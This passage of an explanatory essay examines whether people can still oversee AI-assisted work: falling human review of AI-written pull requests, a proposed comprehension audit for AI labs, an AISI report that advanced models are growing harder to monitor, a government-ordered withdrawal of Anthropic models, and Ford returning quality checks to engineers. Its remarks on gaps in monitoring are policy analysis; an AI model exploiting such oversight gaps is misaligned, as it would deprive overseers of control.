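Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use, and this share barely changed over time. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detected AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted each contributor equally. Accounts that use automation to submit very large numbers of pull requests got much less review. For these accounts, the share fell from about 50% to under 30%, or to about 40% among projects that were active throughout.

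Reviewers left far fewer comments per line of code. Pull requests with detected AI use received 36% as many human comments per thousand lines as pull requests had in early 2024, and the others received 46% as many. Over the same period, the amount of code submitted by the typical regular contributor nearly tripled, so reviewers were writing roughly the same number of comments per contributor as before, or slightly more. Their effort doesn't seem to have fallen, but it hasn't kept pace with the amount of code.

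Review comments are an imperfect sign of attention, since clean code needs fewer of them and automated tools may now catch simple mistakes. AI companies may also work differently from public projects, and some of their staff describe a larger change. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Their proposed remedy, the comprehension audit, resembles a thesis defence. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, study it, and at short notice call in the people responsible for it. Those people must explain how it works, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the results mean. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to produce answers. At least one of them must understand each important aspect of the work, although nobody has to explain inner workings of a neural network that the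 field as a whole doesn't understand. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they have fixed the problem. Repeated failures could force it to withdraw earlier releases.

Auditors would need only a modest sample to detect widespread ignorance. If a share *p* of all projects would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits would find at least one failure 99% of the time. If 5% would fail, auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. A clean result from a small sample doesn't show that failures are rare, because 17 passes in a row would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 16%.

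No AI company has tried the method yet. Staff might cram beforehand, and auditors who depend on a company for money or access might hesitate to fail it. A more fundamental objection is that human understanding may be unnecessary if AI reviews code better than people do, as Anthropic's experiment might suggest. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate on its own. That seems right for now, especially for decisions about what a system should do. Blocking an obviously destructive command requires much less judgment than noticing that a research team has trained a model towards the wrong goal.

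An audit of this kind would test whether people can recognise a problem, and planting errors would test whether they do so during ordinary work. An engineer might explain a training program perfectly in a 90-minute meeting and still approve a harmful change to it on a busy afternoon.

People also need to be able to see what AI systems are doing. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. AISI's earlier report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews to describe ways this could happen.

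### Withdrawing a model

Refusing one action is usually easy, but taking back a whole class of decisions may not be. The United States government ran an unplanned test of withdrawing AI in June 2026. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, and said it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again in late June, and Fable returned on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

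A government could therefore stop a widely used model around the world within hours. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that legal commentators regarded this as the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model. Users had no say. A foreign ministry that had built its work around Fable would have found that another country's officials could switch off part of its operations in an evening.

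The immediate disruption seems to have been small for most users. 9to5Mac reported that Fable sessions ended with an error, but that new sessions ran on the user's chosen default or on Opus 4.8, a somewhat weaker Anthropic model. Companies that had built Fable into their software had to switch to another model themselves.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the withdrawal as a natural experiment, comparing 297 programmers who had used Fable with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable. During the ban, Fable's share of the first group's pull requests fell from 82% to under 1%. The share of pull requests that were merged into a project within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable than without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The programmers also opened about as many pull requests each day as before the ban.

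This shows that replacing one AI model with another can cause very little disruption. It doesn't show how disruptive it would be to do without AI, because the programmers kept using it. Opus 4.8 alone accounted for three-quarters of their pull requests during the ban. The order left all of Anthropic's other models running, whereas a stock-market circuit breaker stops every trading program at once.

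Two other features of the episode made the harm from the ban look small. Fable had been available for only three days, so no company had had time to reorganise around it. Hua's measure of success also depended largely on the programmers' own judgment. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, their authors had accepted 95% into the project themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The measure might therefore have missed a decline in the quality of the work during the ban.

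### Returning work to people

Ford, the American car maker, took the harder step of returning work to people. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Work AI Handed Back* that Ford had given many of its quality checks to automated systems and let go of veteran engineers who used to do them. In June 2026, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because its AI tools had not performed as expected (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*). That week, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality for the first time in 16 years.

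Ford changed the division of work but kept using AI, which it says has also helped improve its quality. The case therefore shows a partial reversal by a company that could see its mistakes. Faulty cars lead to warranty claims and recalls, which gave managers a financial reason to act. Employers face no such expense when hiring software rejects good applicants.

Bussewitz notes that nobody knows how common such reversals are. SHL, a company that sells employment tests, commissioned a survey of 2,036 workers in the United States and Britain. Nearly one in five of the Americans said that an employer had replaced them with AI and then asked them back, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026). Some respondents may have interpreted the question loosely, because that figure is hard to reconcile with the Census Bureau's finding that about 2% of businesses had cut jobs because of AI over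 six months.

The survey is more useful on what people want in return for coming back. Of the returning workers, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted assurances about job security, and 40% wanted to know exactly how the company would use AI in their role. An employer that agreed to all this would pay more than it had before the cuts and give up some of its freedom to automate the work again.

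Ford could still find 350 people who had learned the work before automated systems took it over. In twenty years most of them will have retired, and if AI does the tasks on which junior engineers now learn, there may be few people to replace them at any salary. An organisation can test whether its staff can still work without AI before a crisis forces them to. A bank could switch off its scoring model for one day each quarter, have its officers decide that day's applications without it, and record how many they decided and how many of the loans were later repaid.
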